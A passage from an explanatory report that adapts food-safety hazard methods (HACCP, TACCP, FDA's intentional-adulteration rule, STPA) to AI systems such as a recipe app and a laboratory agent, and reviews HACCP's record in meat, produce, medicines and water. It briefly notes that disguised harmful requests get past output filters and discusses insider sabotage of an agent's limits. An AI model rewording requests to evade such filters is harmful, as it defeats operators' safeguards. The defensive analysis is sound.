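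Rewording a harmful request can also defeat an output filter. *Cooking Up Risks* found in 2026 that general-purpose filters caught only about 56% of disguised harmful requests about food.

### Threat assessment and fraud

BSI's guide describes threat assessment critical control points (TACCP), a method for companies that already have HACCP working. A team that includes people from security, purchasing, personnel and IT considers the company from an attacker's position. BSI's *New guidance helps food and drink sector boost resilience to cyber threats* (2026), which announced the latest edition, lists four questions for the team: who might act against the company, how they might do it, where the company is vulnerable, and how it can stop them. The team judges each possible attacker by motivation, capability, opportunity, and how much the chance of getting caught would deter them.

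Different attackers call for different controls. BSI suggests that unannounced audits may discourage an opportunist, such as a supplier who occasionally adulterates a product. If a laboratory records who made each request to its AI agent, the log could deter an employee who wants to keep their job. It would do little to deter an extremist, who may not mind getting caught afterwards and is deterred only by expecting the attack to fail.

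TACCP controls are less definite than critical control points. A patty that reaches only 71 °C misses the limit in any factory, but how many locked doors a factory needs depends on who might want to get in. BSI's *Food defence* (2026), which describes the new edition, says it isn't practical to identify every potential attack. *Food crime, food defence and food fraud* (Leathers and Harris, 2026) reports that the edition replaces the term "critical controls" with "proportionate controls".

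HACCP and TACCP can produce very different results for the same factory. *An assessment of the influence of elevated hygiene hazards and quality management* (Marc, Mureşan and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to a Romanian manufacturer of plastic films for food. HACCP identified no critical control points, because no hazard scored high enough. TACCP identified three critical areas: raw materials, production, and distribution of the finished film. The controls mostly restricted who could enter, and workers from other stations could no longer change a machine's settings.

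A third method, vulnerability assessment critical control points (VACCP), usually deals with fraud. Smart Food Safe's *Knowing your HACCP from your TACCP and VACCP* (2024) explains that TACCP alone left companies exposed to wider risks in their supply chains. A VACCP team looks for places where a supplier could cheat for profit without anyone noticing. Accounts can help, for example by showing that a company sells more beef mince than it could make from the beef it buys. BSI's guide covers attacks and fraud together. Constable's *What is PAS 96 and why is everyone so excited* (2026) calls this unhelpful for companies whose certification requires a separate programme for each.

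An AI operator can be the victim of fraud too. For example, a hosting company might sell access to a model that the recipe app's operator has tested, but secretly run a cheaper one. The operator's test results then wouldn't apply to the model its customers are using. To detect this, the operator could send the same few hundred requests every week and compare the answers with earlier ones. It could also be suspicious of a price too low to cover the cost of running the model.

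### The American rule on intentional adulteration

US law requires this kind of assessment. *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* (2016) gives the Food and Drug Administration's reasons for the rule, and the current text in the eCFR, 21 CFR Part 121, sets out the duties. The rule covers attacks intended to cause "wide scale public health harm" and exempts companies with average sales below $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation.

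A company must examine every step in its process and consider three things:

- how much harm a contaminant would do if someone added it there
- how easily a person could get to the food
- how likely an attacker would be to succeed in contaminating it

The assessment has to consider an attacker who works at the site. The FDA regards insiders as the highest threat and gives the example of a contract worker at the Japanese company Aqlifoods who contaminated frozen food with a pesticide in 2013. At least 2,843 people became mildly ill, and the company recalled 6.4 million packages.

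If a step has a significant vulnerability and a control there is essential, it becomes an "actionable process step". This is the rule's counterpart to a critical control point, but it is often a different step. At the patty factory, the oven is the critical control point for *Salmonella*, while the actionable process step could be the mixer, where one person can reach an open batch that will become thousands of patties.

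FDA calls its approach "HACCP-type", but it dropped several HACCP requirements. The company must explain in writing why each control should work, but doesn't have to validate it, because a factory can't measure how many attackers a locked lid would stop, whereas a laboratory can count the bacteria that survive cooking. The company also doesn't have to evaluate all the affected food after a lapse, because leaving a mixer unlocked for an hour most likely does no harm, unlike undercooking a patty, which probably makes it unsafe.

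| | HACCP | TACCP | VACCP | American rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Accident | Anyone with ill intent | Someone who cheats for profit | An attacker who wants to harm many people |
| Main judgement | What is reasonably likely to go wrong | Who might attack, and how | Where cheating would go unnoticed | Where an attacker could do most harm |
| Example at the patty factory | Cook to 74 °C | Check the identity of contractors | Test deliveries for added water | Lock the mixer |

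FDA didn't quantify the rule's benefits because it didn't know how many attacks the rule would prevent. Instead, it calculated how many the rule would have to prevent to justify its cost, which is $90 million to $150 million a year for American companies. The rule would have to prevent 28 to 48 attacks a year like those that had already happened in the United States, or one catastrophic attack with thousands of deaths every 270 to 460 years.

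A laboratory can do the same calculation. Suppose having a second person approve every change to the agent's limits would cost $20,000 a year, and one act of sabotage would cause $5 million in harm. The second approval is worth the money if it prevents one such act in 250 years. Someone still has to judge whether that is plausible, but that is easier than estimating the exact probability of sabotage.

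### Where misuse of an AI system can be stopped

BSI and FDA wrote their methods for food, so the application to AI here is original analysis. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Accident | Misuse | Control against the misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe app | A cook undercooks chicken | A customer wants to make someone else ill | Accept only food items, and refuse requests for harmful recipes |
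| Laboratory agent | The agent uses the wrong unit | An employee asks for a toxic compound, or raises a limit | Make only compounds on the approved list, and have a second person approve changes |
| Robot arm | Someone steps into the arm's path | An intruder on the network turns off the distance check | Use an interlock that no software can turn off |

The best place for a control against accidents was close to the machine. The laboratory's pre-execution check also stops a malicious user from overheating a vial on the laboratory's own block, because it rejects the setting regardless of motive. But a person who wants a harmful procedure can copy the text and carry it out somewhere else, where the operator has no checks, interlocks or sensors.

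When someone seeks instructions in order to cause harm, the operator's last chance to act is before it releases the text. The model's refusals and the output filter provide only background protection against accidents, but here they are the operator's main controls. A mistake is also harder to correct, because an attacker will keep the instructions, whereas a cook who is warned about a bad recipe can be expected to cooperate. Any later control has to come from other organisations, such as chemical suppliers that check their customers.

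An employee who raises a limit is the laboratory equivalent of FDA's inside attacker. The Toronto researcher whose larger limit went straight into the database meant no harm, but a saboteur could have made a change the same way. A HACCP team might record this as a gap in paperwork, while a TACCP team would check who has the database password.

An AI operator also has to decide how to treat people whose intentions it doesn't know. Most people who ask whether bleach and ammonia are dangerous together presumably want to avoid an accident, so refusing to answer would make them less safe. The app can tell them that the mixture releases toxic gas and to keep the products apart, which gives an attacker very little help. For more hazardous procedures, the operator could require users to prove who they are and where they work. A laboratory can do this easily because it knows its staff, but a free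 recipe app would lose many users if it did the same.

Attackers react to controls, unlike the bacteria in a factory's HACCP plan. FDA notes that terrorist groups have turned to less protected targets when others became harder to attack. If one app improves its filter, some of its malicious users will likewise try another app or download a model and run it themselves, so the filter protects the operator more than the public.

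The American rule requires a company to review its whole plan at least every three years, and sooner if it learns of a new vulnerability. Three years is far too long for an AI system whose model may change every few months, so an operator would have to rely mostly on reviews prompted by new vulnerabilities.

### When every part works

Harm can also arise when nobody intends it and nothing breaks. Suppose a recipe app gives a customer one recipe for marinated chicken and another for a sauce, each safe by itself. A filter that checks the recipes one at a time would pass both. But to save time, the customer uses the leftover marinade as the sauce without boiling it, so the sauce contains juices from raw chicken.

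*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the ideas of safety engineer Nancy Leveson to AI. Leveson argues that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety" and that accidents often occur because the person or system controlling a process has an incorrect model of it.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives a spacecraft example of an unsafe interaction. A lander extends its legs during descent, and the sensors register the resulting vibration as a touchdown. The computer then turns off the thruster, as it should after landing, but the craft is still in the air and crashes. Making the computer more reliable wouldn't have prevented the crash, because it did what its designers intended.

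Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) can miss an accident in which no component fails. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) looks for departures from the intended process, such as too much heat or flow. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people want to avoid and works back to the instructions that could cause them. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the standard directions for using it.

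### STPA and the swapped vials

For example, a chemist loads a rack of sealed vials of toluene onto the heating block from case (b) at 2.00 pm, and a scanner reads their barcodes. The agent sends a command to set the block to 90 °C. The command passes the pre-execution check, because 90 °C is below the maximum for toluene, and joins a queue.

At 2.04, a second chemist finds the block cold and apparently unused, and replaces the rack with sealed vials of acetone. At 2.05, the heater receives the command and starts to warm the block to 90 °C. Acetone boils at 56 °C, so a vial may burst.

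The agent chose the right temperature for toluene, the barcodes were correct, the check applied the right limit and the heater is accurate. The fixed cut-out doesn't act until 105 °C. Even a second probe that cuts the power at the loaded solvent's maximum temperature would use the limit for toluene, because the record lists toluene.

In step 1, the team lists the losses it wants to avoid. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* lists economic loss and deaths from toxic exposure in a similar exercise on a chemical reactor. For the heating block, the losses could be an injury and the destruction of samples. The team then identifies the hazard, which in STPA is a state of the whole system that could lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. This definition is broader than the Codex one. The hazard here is that the block heats a sealed vial above the maximum temperature for its contents,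 so the team writes a rule that the block must never heat a sealed vial above that temperature.

**Step 2: the control structure.** The team draws everyone and everything that can affect the vials, with arrows down for instructions and arrows up for feedback. It also notes what each controller has to go on. Part of the drawing, in table form, would be:

| Controller | Action | Picture of the block at 2.05 | Where it comes from |
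|---|---|---|---|
| Control software | Starts the heater | It holds toluene | The scan at 2.00 |
| Second chemist | Changes the rack | Nobody else needs it | The block was cold |

The software's model and the chemist's understanding are both wrong. The diagram has no arrow carrying information about the new rack to the software or about the queue to the chemist.

**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** For each instruction, the team considers four ways in which it could be dangerous:

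| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The software doesn't cancel the command after someone changes the rack |
| Given when it is unsafe | The software starts heating to 90 °C while the block holds acetone |
| At the wrong time or in the wrong order | The software starts the heater before the scanner has read the new rack |
| Too long or too short | The software keeps the heater on after the half hour, when a chemist reaches in for the vials |

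In step 4, the team identifies loss scenarios, which explain why each of these could happen. The software might start heating acetone because the scanner reads the vials only when someone loads a rack through the normal procedure. The queue might hold the command for a minute or three hours, and a longer wait leaves more time for a swap. The second chemist might assume a cold block is free because it has no display to show otherwise.

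Each scenario leads to a requirement. The block could have a lid that locks as soon as the scanner has read the rack and stays locked until the samples are cool. If someone has to open it early, the software would cancel the command and require a new scan. A display could show "reserved until 2.35" while the command waits.

The team then analyses the new design, since a control can create new problems. A locked lid might prevent a chemist from removing a vial that has started to leak, so it needs an emergency release that also cuts the power. If the lid is too inconvenient, staff may tape down its switch.

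### What the flow diagram would show

A HACCP flow diagram of the same laboratory runs from the chemist's request through the procedure and the check to the heating. A team using it would find several related hazards, including a wrong temperature, a faulty thermostat and a mislabelled bottle. The diagram wouldn't show the swap, because changing someone else's rack isn't a step in the process.

A good HACCP team might still find the problem, because it has to confirm the diagram on site, and someone who spends an afternoon beside the block may see a colleague move a rack. But that depends on luck or experience. The STPA drawing leads the team to the problem directly, because the team has to ask how the software would get information about what is in the block at the moment of heating.

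The robot arm in case (c) could have a similar problem. Suppose it has just gripped a pan of oil on the hob when a person comes close. The arm stops, as it should, but the hob keeps heating because the pan is still there. A flow diagram with separate steps for heating and carrying could show a working control at each step, but a control diagram would show that the hob receives no signal when the arm stops.

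### Adapting STPA to AI

*From Silos to Systems* tested whether STPA works for AI and turned the results into a guide called PHASE, for process-oriented hazard analysis for AI systems. It covers three cases:

- In the Netherlands, a linear regression model is meant to warn doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis. A doctor makes the final decision.
- In Canada, a system learns by trial and error how much insulin an artificial pancreas should give each patient. No person approves each dose.
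- Artists use image generators to make storyboards for videos.

The lead author did the analyses, using published work, eight months of meetings with the insulin researchers, and interviews and a workshop on the image generators. The four steps carried over, but three needed changes.

In step 1, the list of losses had to go beyond injury and damage. For the storyboards, it included losses of creativity and diversity. PHASE also had to move the boundary of the analysis from the model to its development and use, because developers could control their data and design choices but not what the model learned, and the people who used an image generator controlled how they produced and shared the pictures.

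Step 2 had to allow for roles that change. The sepsis model gives advice if a doctor may ignore it, but in effect it controls the doctor if the hospital requires staff to follow its alerts, so the same software needs a different diagram under each policy. The laboratory diagram would also depend on whether the chemist may override the agent's schedule or must follow it.

Step 3 needed little change, though whether an action was unsafe often depended more on its social setting than on its exact timing. Step 4 needed a new kind of scenario, in which the system's abilities or uses grow faster than its safeguards. For example, an update might let the laboratory agent queue jobs a day ahead. No part would become less reliable, but other people would have much longer to change the rack before a job ran.

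In the sepsis case, an audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable but miss the risk that a baby dies because a doctor misunderstands an alert or trusts it too much. PHASE traces such a harm back to the data, the model or the doctor's use of it, which also helps to identify who could have prevented the harm.

The study is good evidence that an analyst can use STPA on quite different AI systems, but weaker evidence that using it prevents harm, which the study didn't measure. None of the three systems was an agent that plans its own tasks, so applying STPA to the laboratory agent would test it on a new kind of system.

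### What STPA costs

STPA can produce a very long list of hazards. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used it with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o to analyze a simple app that recommends hiking trails. They listed 20 stakeholder groups, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. One hazard that a developer could easily overlook was that the app might recommend a trail when conditions are dangerous.

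The model analysed the losses in a few minutes for less than $2, but people still had to judge the results. GPT-4o helped suggest 10 to 15 possible controls for each hazard, or at least 500 for the whole list, but Hong and colleagues pursued controls for only three hazards. To limit the work, PHASE recommends that analysts list no more than ten losses and start with two to six hazards.

The results also depend on who does the analysis. Analysts choose which losses count and where the system ends, and a careless team can leave out the second chemist as easily as a HACCP team can. *From Silos to Systems* recommends that several people with different backgrounds work separately and then compare their lists. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for step 4, partly because new users can get stuck there and partly to help them find gaps.

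HACCP narrows its list to significant hazards, but STPA has no equivalent step. A guide from VTT, a Finnish research centre, treats both security and the ranking of results as extensions to the basic method. A laboratory worried about sabotage would therefore need to add the security extension to STPA or use TACCP alongside it.

STPA also does not supply numerical limits. It yields the rule that the block must not overheat a sealed vial, but the laboratory still needs the boiling point of acetone and measurements of the block to set the limit at 51 °C. The two methods are therefore easy to combine. After using STPA to find the swap, the laboratory can make the start of heating a critical control point. The critical limit is that nobody has opened the lid since the last scan, which a switch can detect. If someone has, the software cancels the command and a chemist scans the rack again. Every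 morning, the verifier can load a rack of water, open the lid after the scan and confirm that the heater stays off.

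## How well HACCP has worked in food and other industries

The largest test of HACCP came from the US Department of Agriculture's food inspection service, which required meat and poultry plants across the country to use it (FSIS, 1996). The rule took effect in stages between January 1998 and January 2000, starting with the largest plants. Plants of the same size had to start together, so there was no group of similar plants without HACCP for comparison. Most of the evidence therefore compares *Salmonella* before and after HACCP was introduced.

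### Contamination fell

Restaurant Business, a trade magazine, reported the first combined results for plants of all sizes. The figures are the share of samples that contained *Salmonella*.

| Product | Before HACCP | 1998–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Broiler chickens | 20% | 10.2% |
| Market hogs | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| Cows and bulls | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Steers and heifers | 1.0% | 0.3% |

These comparisons are rough. USDA cautioned after the first year that its results from 199 large plants weren't a random sample of American production. Laboratories also changed their test methods over the years, and WATTAgNet, a poultry industry publication, doubts whether later results can be compared with the 20% baseline.

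Even if the fall is real, HACCP may not have caused all of it. The same rule required written sanitation procedures, made slaughter plants test for *E. coli*, and set a maximum share of samples that could contain *Salmonella*. A plant might have improved because it cleaned better, or because its managers knew that inspectors would test its chickens.

Williams, Ebel and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry*, analysed more than 650,000 samples that FSIS took between 2000 and 2018. *Salmonella* became less common overall, but the trend differed between products and sometimes reversed, and they couldn't determine from the data what caused the changes.

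### Estimates of illness avoided

An earlier study by Williams and Ebel estimated that the rule prevented about 190,000 cases of *Salmonella* illness from chicken. This seems more likely to be a yearly figure than a total for several years. The NCC Washington Report (2012), a chicken industry newsletter, compares the single year 2000 with 1995, and The Poultry Site's *Effects on Food Safety Performance in Chicken Slaughter Establishments* (2017) also gives 190,000 as an annual reduction, with little further effect after 2000. However, Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012) describes it as the total between 1996 and 2000.

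The number comes from a model, which also estimated that the share of contaminated carcasses fell by 56%. If illness fell in the same proportion, chicken would have caused about 340,000 cases in 1995 and 150,000 in 2000. That is plausible, but halving the number of contaminated chickens may not halve the number of people who get ill.

Other policies changed around the time HACCP was introduced. The American consumer group CSPI (2024) credits a 1994 ban on a dangerous strain of *E. coli* in ground beef with cutting *E. coli* illness by more than 40% over the next decade. HACCP came into force during that decade, so it could also have contributed to the fall.

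### Cleaner chicken without less illness

More recent American figures cast doubt on the link between contamination and illness. According to FSIS (2022), the number of chicken samples with *Salmonella* fell by more than half between 2017 and 2021, but human infections did not demonstrably fall. FSIS's *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* (2024) reports that the infection rate rose from 15.0 per 100,000 people in 2006–2008 to 17.1 in 2019.

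One possible reason is that most infections don't come from chicken. The main surveillance network covers 15% of Americans and records about 7,600 cases a year. FSIS estimates that 66% of infections come from food, that people catch 89% of them inside the country, and that chicken causes 17.3% of the cases that remain:

7,600 × 0.66 × 0.89 × 0.173 ≈ 772.

Only about a tenth of the recorded cases are therefore due to chicken. If HACCP halved that number, the total would fall by about 5%, which an increase from vegetables or pet reptiles could easily hide. (To get a national figure, FSIS multiplies the 772 by 24.3 to allow for undiagnosed cases and divides by 0.15, which gives 125,115 a year.)

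The tests may also measure the wrong thing, because a sample counts as positive however many bacteria it contains and whether or not they belong to a type that often makes people ill. NACMCF (2023), the committee that advises USDA on microbiology, notes that two types linked to poultry have declined, probably partly because of chicken vaccines, while Enteritidis and Infantis cause a growing share of illness. *Salmonella Enteritidis in Broiler Chickens, United States, 2000–2005* found Enteritidis in a growing number of plants soon after HACCP was introduced.

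Consumer Reports' *CR Comments on FSIS Salmonella Framework* (2022) points out that the three most worrying types rose from 40.8% to 50.3% of the *Salmonella* found in chicken between 2016 and 2019, while chicken's share of human cases also rose. This supports a switch to testing for particular types, but the three types' share can rise even as the number of chickens carrying them falls. If total contamination halved while their share grew by that much, about 38% fewer chickens would carry them.

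Americans also ate 15% more chicken per person in 2017 than in 1998. One study FSIS cites found that illness from poultry-associated types was declining while illness from other types was rising. That would suggest that controls on poultry were working, but those types also occur in other foods, and poultry's share of outbreaks hasn't fallen. HACCP may well have prevented illness that the national total is too crude to show, but the evidence doesn't establish that it did.

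Raw chicken is also a hard case for HACCP, because nothing in the slaughterhouse reliably kills the bacteria. A plant that makes minced chicken can meet the FSIS standard with *Salmonella* in 25% of its samples. Since a court ruling in 2001, FSIS hasn't been able to shut a plant down just for failing the standard. In 2024 the agency proposed banning raw poultry that had high levels of *Salmonella*, including any of the most harmful types, but it withdrew the proposal in April 2025. FSIS estimated that the ban would have reduced the cost of chicken-related illness by only about $4 million a year, while a separate study put the total cost at $2.8 billion.

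The same gap could appear in an AI system. Suppose a recipe app's operator raises the share of poultry recipes with a thermometer instruction from 90% to 100%. If cooks ignore the instruction, or if most illness comes from leftover rice, customers will be hardly any safer. The operator would learn more by asking a few hundred customers what temperature their chicken reached.

### Comparisons in Thailand and Sweden

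Comparing plants with and without HACCP avoids some of the problems of before-and-after figures. *Evaluation of the Containment of Antimicrobial-Resistant Salmonella Species* compared two pig slaughterhouses in northeast Thailand, using 720 samples from pigs and their carcasses. Contamination fell by an average of 49% between the live pig and the carcass in the slaughterhouse with HACCP, and rose by 14% in the other.

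The difference is large, but there was only one slaughterhouse of each kind, so a newer building or a better manager could also explain it. The HACCP slaughterhouse also received pigs with more *Salmonella*, so it had more room to improve. Researchers isolated the bacteria 110 times from its pigs and 23 times from its carcasses. At the other site, isolates also fell, from 66 in pigs to 31 in carcasses, so the 14% rise doesn't appear in every measure.

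*The Importance of Hazard Analysis by Critical Control Point* tracks the number of Swedish broiler flocks infected with *Salmonella* as feed mills adopted HACCP-based monitoring, voluntarily from 1984 and by law from 1991. The number changed little for four years and then fell considerably. But in 1984 Sweden also made testing of flocks before slaughter compulsory and stopped compensating farmers for destroying infected birds, which gave farmers a strong financial reason to keep *Salmonella* out, whatever the feed mills did.

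### Boar's Head: a hazard the plan ruled out

In 2024, liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, caused one of the worst recent outbreaks of *Listeria* in the United States. FSIS's *Review of the Boar’s Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) reports that 61 people, with a median age of 78, fell ill in 19 states. Sixty went to hospital and ten died. The company recalled more than 7 million pounds of meat.

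The plant cooked its meat, but the meat was exposed to contamination again before packing. *Listeria* can grow in a refrigerator, so a few cells from a dirty surface can become dangerous by the time someone eats the meat. According to FSIS's *Revision of the NOTICE of SUSPENSION* (2024), the plant's hazard analysis nevertheless rated *Listeria* as "not reasonably likely to occur", on the grounds that sanitation would control it. The plant used neither a treatment after cooking nor an ingredient or process that slows the bacteria's growth, the two extra protections that US rules offer.

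Inspectors at the plant recorded meat residue on supposedly clean equipment, black mould, insects and water dripping on exposed products. *Boar's Head inspection documents show years of safety problems preceded outbreak* (Beach, 2026) traces the problems to at least 2019. When investigators took 81 samples in July 2024, the only positive came from a pallet jack that workers moved between all the production lines. Staff also moved between lines, and the plant had no written rules on when they had to change gloves and aprons.

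The official measures gave little warning. FSIS (2024) lists 35 violations in 1,048 inspection tasks over six months. But the score FSIS used as an early warning counted only the violations most relevant to public health, and the plant's score of 1.47% was below the cut-off of 2.49%. Every product sample in those six months was acceptable. FSIS tested the plant's products once a month, its highest routine frequency. If one package in 100 had contained *Listeria*, twelve monthly tests would have had an 89% chance of missing it.

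The main failure was in the hazard analysis. The plan left out *Listeria* because sanitation was supposed to control it, and nobody changed the plan when inspectors found that sanitation was failing. Staff had to fix each violation, but FSIS now says inspectors should also consider whether repeated violations are signs of a wider failure. A laboratory could make the same mistake with its AI agent. If it leaves dangerous mixtures out of its plan because the model's safety training makes them unlikely, and then treats each dangerous command as a separate glitch, it may never recheck that assumption.

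The plant reopened in February 2026 with a control in addition to sanitation, according to Business Observer's *After changes, Boar’s Head reopens plant tied to listeria outbreak*. The Independent's *Boar’s Head plant reopens after listeria outbreak that killed 10 people* reports that inspectors had recently found similar problems at another of the company's plants. FSIS has also changed its methods, and *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026) describes how testing will extend to the shops that slice the meat.

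### Peanut Corporation of America: records that were false

The 2008–2009 outbreak linked to Peanut Corporation of America was larger. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 714 people ill with *Salmonella* in 46 states, and the infection may have contributed to nine deaths. The company sold peanut butter and paste to other manufacturers, so its customers had to recall thousands of products, from crackers to ice cream.

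Roasting can kill *Salmonella* in peanuts, which makes it the obvious critical control point. But FDA inspectors found that the company's plant in Blakely, Georgia, had no evidence that its roaster's temperature and belt speed were enough to kill the bacteria. The roof also leaked, and any bacteria that rainwater carries in after roasting stay in the product.

The company's own tests had found *Salmonella* several times. It shipped the products anyway, in some cases after a second test came back negative, and sent customers false certificates of safety. A private auditor had rated the plant "superior" in 2008. In 2015 a court sentenced the chief executive, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison.

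A better hazard analysis wouldn't have been enough here, because managers knew about the hazard and hid it. At Boar's Head, by contrast, inspectors had accurately recorded the poor conditions. Preventing such fraud requires sending test results to someone other than the seller. For an AI operator, that could mean showing a customer or regulator the failed tests as well as the certificate.

### Why American law went beyond critical control points

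Congress passed the Food Safety Modernization Act in December 2010, after the peanut outbreak and several others, and the president signed it the following month. FDA's main rule under the act, from 2015, keeps the structure of HACCP but replaces the focus on critical control points with a wider set of "preventive controls". (A separate rule covers intentional adulteration.)

| Preventive control | Example | Why a critical control point may not be enough |
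|---|---|---|
| Process | Roast peanuts at a validated temperature | It usually is enough |
| Sanitation | Clean the line and swab it for *Listeria* | Contamination can arrive after the kill step |
| Allergen | Clean between products and check labels | Heat doesn't make peanut protein safe |
| Supply chain | Audit a supplier of peanut paste | The buyer may not cook the ingredient again |

Not all of the wider controls need a numerical limit. A temperature can separate acceptable from unacceptable roasting, but no single reading can show that a floor is clean. The factory still has to monitor the cleaning, correct failures and keep records. It also needs a recall plan if it has identified a hazard that requires a preventive control.

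The FDA rule also changes the hazard analysis by requiring the team to judge how likely each hazard would be without any preventive control, whereas Codex has the team assume that good hygiene is in place. Under FDA's approach, if sanitation makes *Listeria* unlikely, that is a reason to put sanitation in the plan. Boar's Head wasn't subject to this rule, because USDA regulates meat plants under its own HACCP requirements.

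### Fresh produce has no kill step

Lettuce shows the limits of critical control points most clearly. Bacteria can reach it through irrigation water, manure, wild animals or a worker's hands, and the customer eats it raw. Washing typically removes 90 to 99% of the bacteria, whereas a six-log heat treatment kills 99.9999%. Washing can also spread bacteria from one contaminated leaf to a whole batch if the water contains too little disinfectant.

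The FDA's rule for farms therefore sets standards for water, manure, animals, equipment and workers' hygiene, and doesn't require each farm to write a HACCP plan. These measures make contamination less likely, but none of them can make up for a failure in the others the way cooking in an oven can.

Outbreaks still occur. *FDA report withholds information on what produce sickened more than 100* (Beach, 2026) describes one in which a common produce ingredient infected 119 people with *Salmonella* and put 19 in hospital. FDA redacted the ingredient's name from its report, which makes it harder for other growers to learn from the outbreak and revise their own hazard analyses.

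A chatbot that gives dangerous instructions to someone who will follow them immediately is like the lettuce farm, because the developer controls no step after the filter. A laboratory that checks every heater setting before heating starts is much more like the patty factory.

### Medicines and drinking water

The drug and drinking water industries have also borrowed from HACCP. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and manufacturers, adopted its risk management guideline, Q9, in 2005 and revised it in 2023. The World Health Organization introduced water safety plans in its 2004 drinking water guidelines.

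| | Medicines | Drinking water |
|---|---|---|
| What they kept | Hazard analysis, control points and limits, if the company chooses HACCP | A team, a diagram of the system, hazard analysis, limits, monitoring and written responses |
| What they changed | HACCP is one optional tool among several, and the guideline covers poor quality as well as direct injury | The plan runs from the river to the tap and relies on several barriers in a row |
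| What made it possible | An approved process that changes rarely | A fixed treatment plant and fast measurements |

HACCP suits the manufacture of sterile medicines because operators can measure the critical step, sterilisation, in every batch. A standard steam cycle for liquids is 15 minutes at 121 °C. Testing a sample of the finished vials can miss contaminated ones, just as testing a few chicken patties can. ICH Q9, the guideline on quality risk management for medicines, says HACCP is most useful when a company understands its product and process well enough to identify the critical points. For other problems, Q9 lists tools such as failure modes and effects analysis.

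Water treatment plants, like AI operators, often can't wait for slow test results before releasing what they produce. A laboratory takes about a day to grow *E. coli* from a water sample, and by then people have drunk the water. Plants therefore monitor quicker signs, such as cloudiness and chlorine. WHO advises at least 0.5 milligrams of free chlorine per litre after 30 minutes of contact, at a pH below 8.

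The parasite *Cryptosporidium* survives ordinary chlorination, so a good chlorine reading doesn't prove that water is safe to drink. A water treatment plant also needs filtration or ultraviolet light. If treatment fails, the utility can tell people to boil their water, but as with a recipe that tells the cook to use a thermometer, this works only if people read the warning and follow it.

Many countries now use water safety plans, and drug regulators around the world accept Q9. Wide adoption shows that organisations can use these methods outside food, but it isn't evidence that they prevent illness.

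### What a new field would need

The successes and failures in these industries suggest several conditions for using HACCP elsewhere. The list is original analysis.

1. The process has to stay the same long enough for someone to study it. Steam sterilisation does, while a model that its supplier updates every month may not.
2. Some step must control the hazard reliably, after which nothing can bring it back. Lettuce has no such step, and at Boar's Head contamination arrived after it.
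3. The operator needs a measurement that is faster than the harm and closely related to it. Chlorine works for most bacteria in water, but the share of chickens with any *Salmonella* has been a poor guide to illness.
4. The operator has to be able to act on a bad reading, by stopping the process, holding the product or warning people in time.
5. Someone must check the background measures on which the plan relies, and reopen the hazard analysis when they fail.
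6. A person who doesn't profit from the product needs to see the bad results and have the power to act on them.
7. Somebody has to count the injuries and trace them to their source.

A laboratory agent with a short list of solvents and its own heating block could meet the first six conditions if the laboratory controls model updates. A robot arm in a fenced area could too, but a household robot would have difficulty meeting the first two. The recipe app fails the third condition for undercooked chicken because its operator has no reading from the pan.

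The last condition is a problem for all three. Investigators could connect 61 patients in 19 states to one liverwurst plant because laboratories had sequenced the *Listeria* from the patients and the meat. *Salmonella* from an undercooked chicken thigh looks the same whether the recipe came from an app or a cookbook, and a doctor has little reason to ask which it was. To find out whether its controls prevent illness, an operator would have to ask its customers whether they had been ill and compare their answers with those of people who cooked from ordinary recipes.

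## HACCP compared with AI risk management frameworks and laws

Companies that build or use AI already have other risk frameworks and laws to follow. The US government and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish voluntary frameworks, the European Union has laws on AI and on machines, and many of the largest AI companies have written their own safety policies. These overlap with HACCP in places but differ a great deal in what they require of a company.

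### Voluntary frameworks from NIST and ISO

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** set policies and decide who is responsible for what.
- **Map:** describe the system, its setting and its risks.
- **Measure:** test for those risks and track them.
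- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, and how.

NIST says that the actions under these headings aren't a checklist and don't have to follow a fixed order. A team must apply HACCP's principles in order, because it can't set a critical limit before choosing the step where the limit applies. NIST also "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so each organisation decides how much risk to accept. The laboratory in case (b) could work through all four functions, name the person who approves new solvents and test its agent on hundreds of requests without ever writing down that a block holding sealed acetone must stay at or below 51 °C.

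NIST later added a profile for generative AI. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes it as a set of proposed actions that an organisation can fit to its own goals. The profile covers twelve kinds of risk, including harmful bias, loss of privacy and "confabulation" (confident false statements). Confabulation would include an invented cooking time for chicken as well as less dangerous errors, such as an invented book title.

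Two newer NIST projects come closer to HACCP. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposes a profile for AI in critical infrastructure, including the industrial control systems that run physical equipment. The other project is a draft cybersecurity profile for AI. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, it advises organisations to define conditions for disabling an AI system's autonomy when they respond to a risk. A laboratory could turn this into a corrective action, such as "after three refused commands in an hour, the agent can't use the heater until a chemist has checked it". However, the draft leaves organisations to choose the conditions, and it deals with cyberattacks rather than physical hazards such as overheated vials.

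ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have two relevant standards. ISO/IEC 23894 gives only guidance on AI risk management. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how a company manages AI, and an outside auditor can certify a company that meets them. The company must assess and treat its AI risks, consider the effects on people and society, audit itself, and correct failures.

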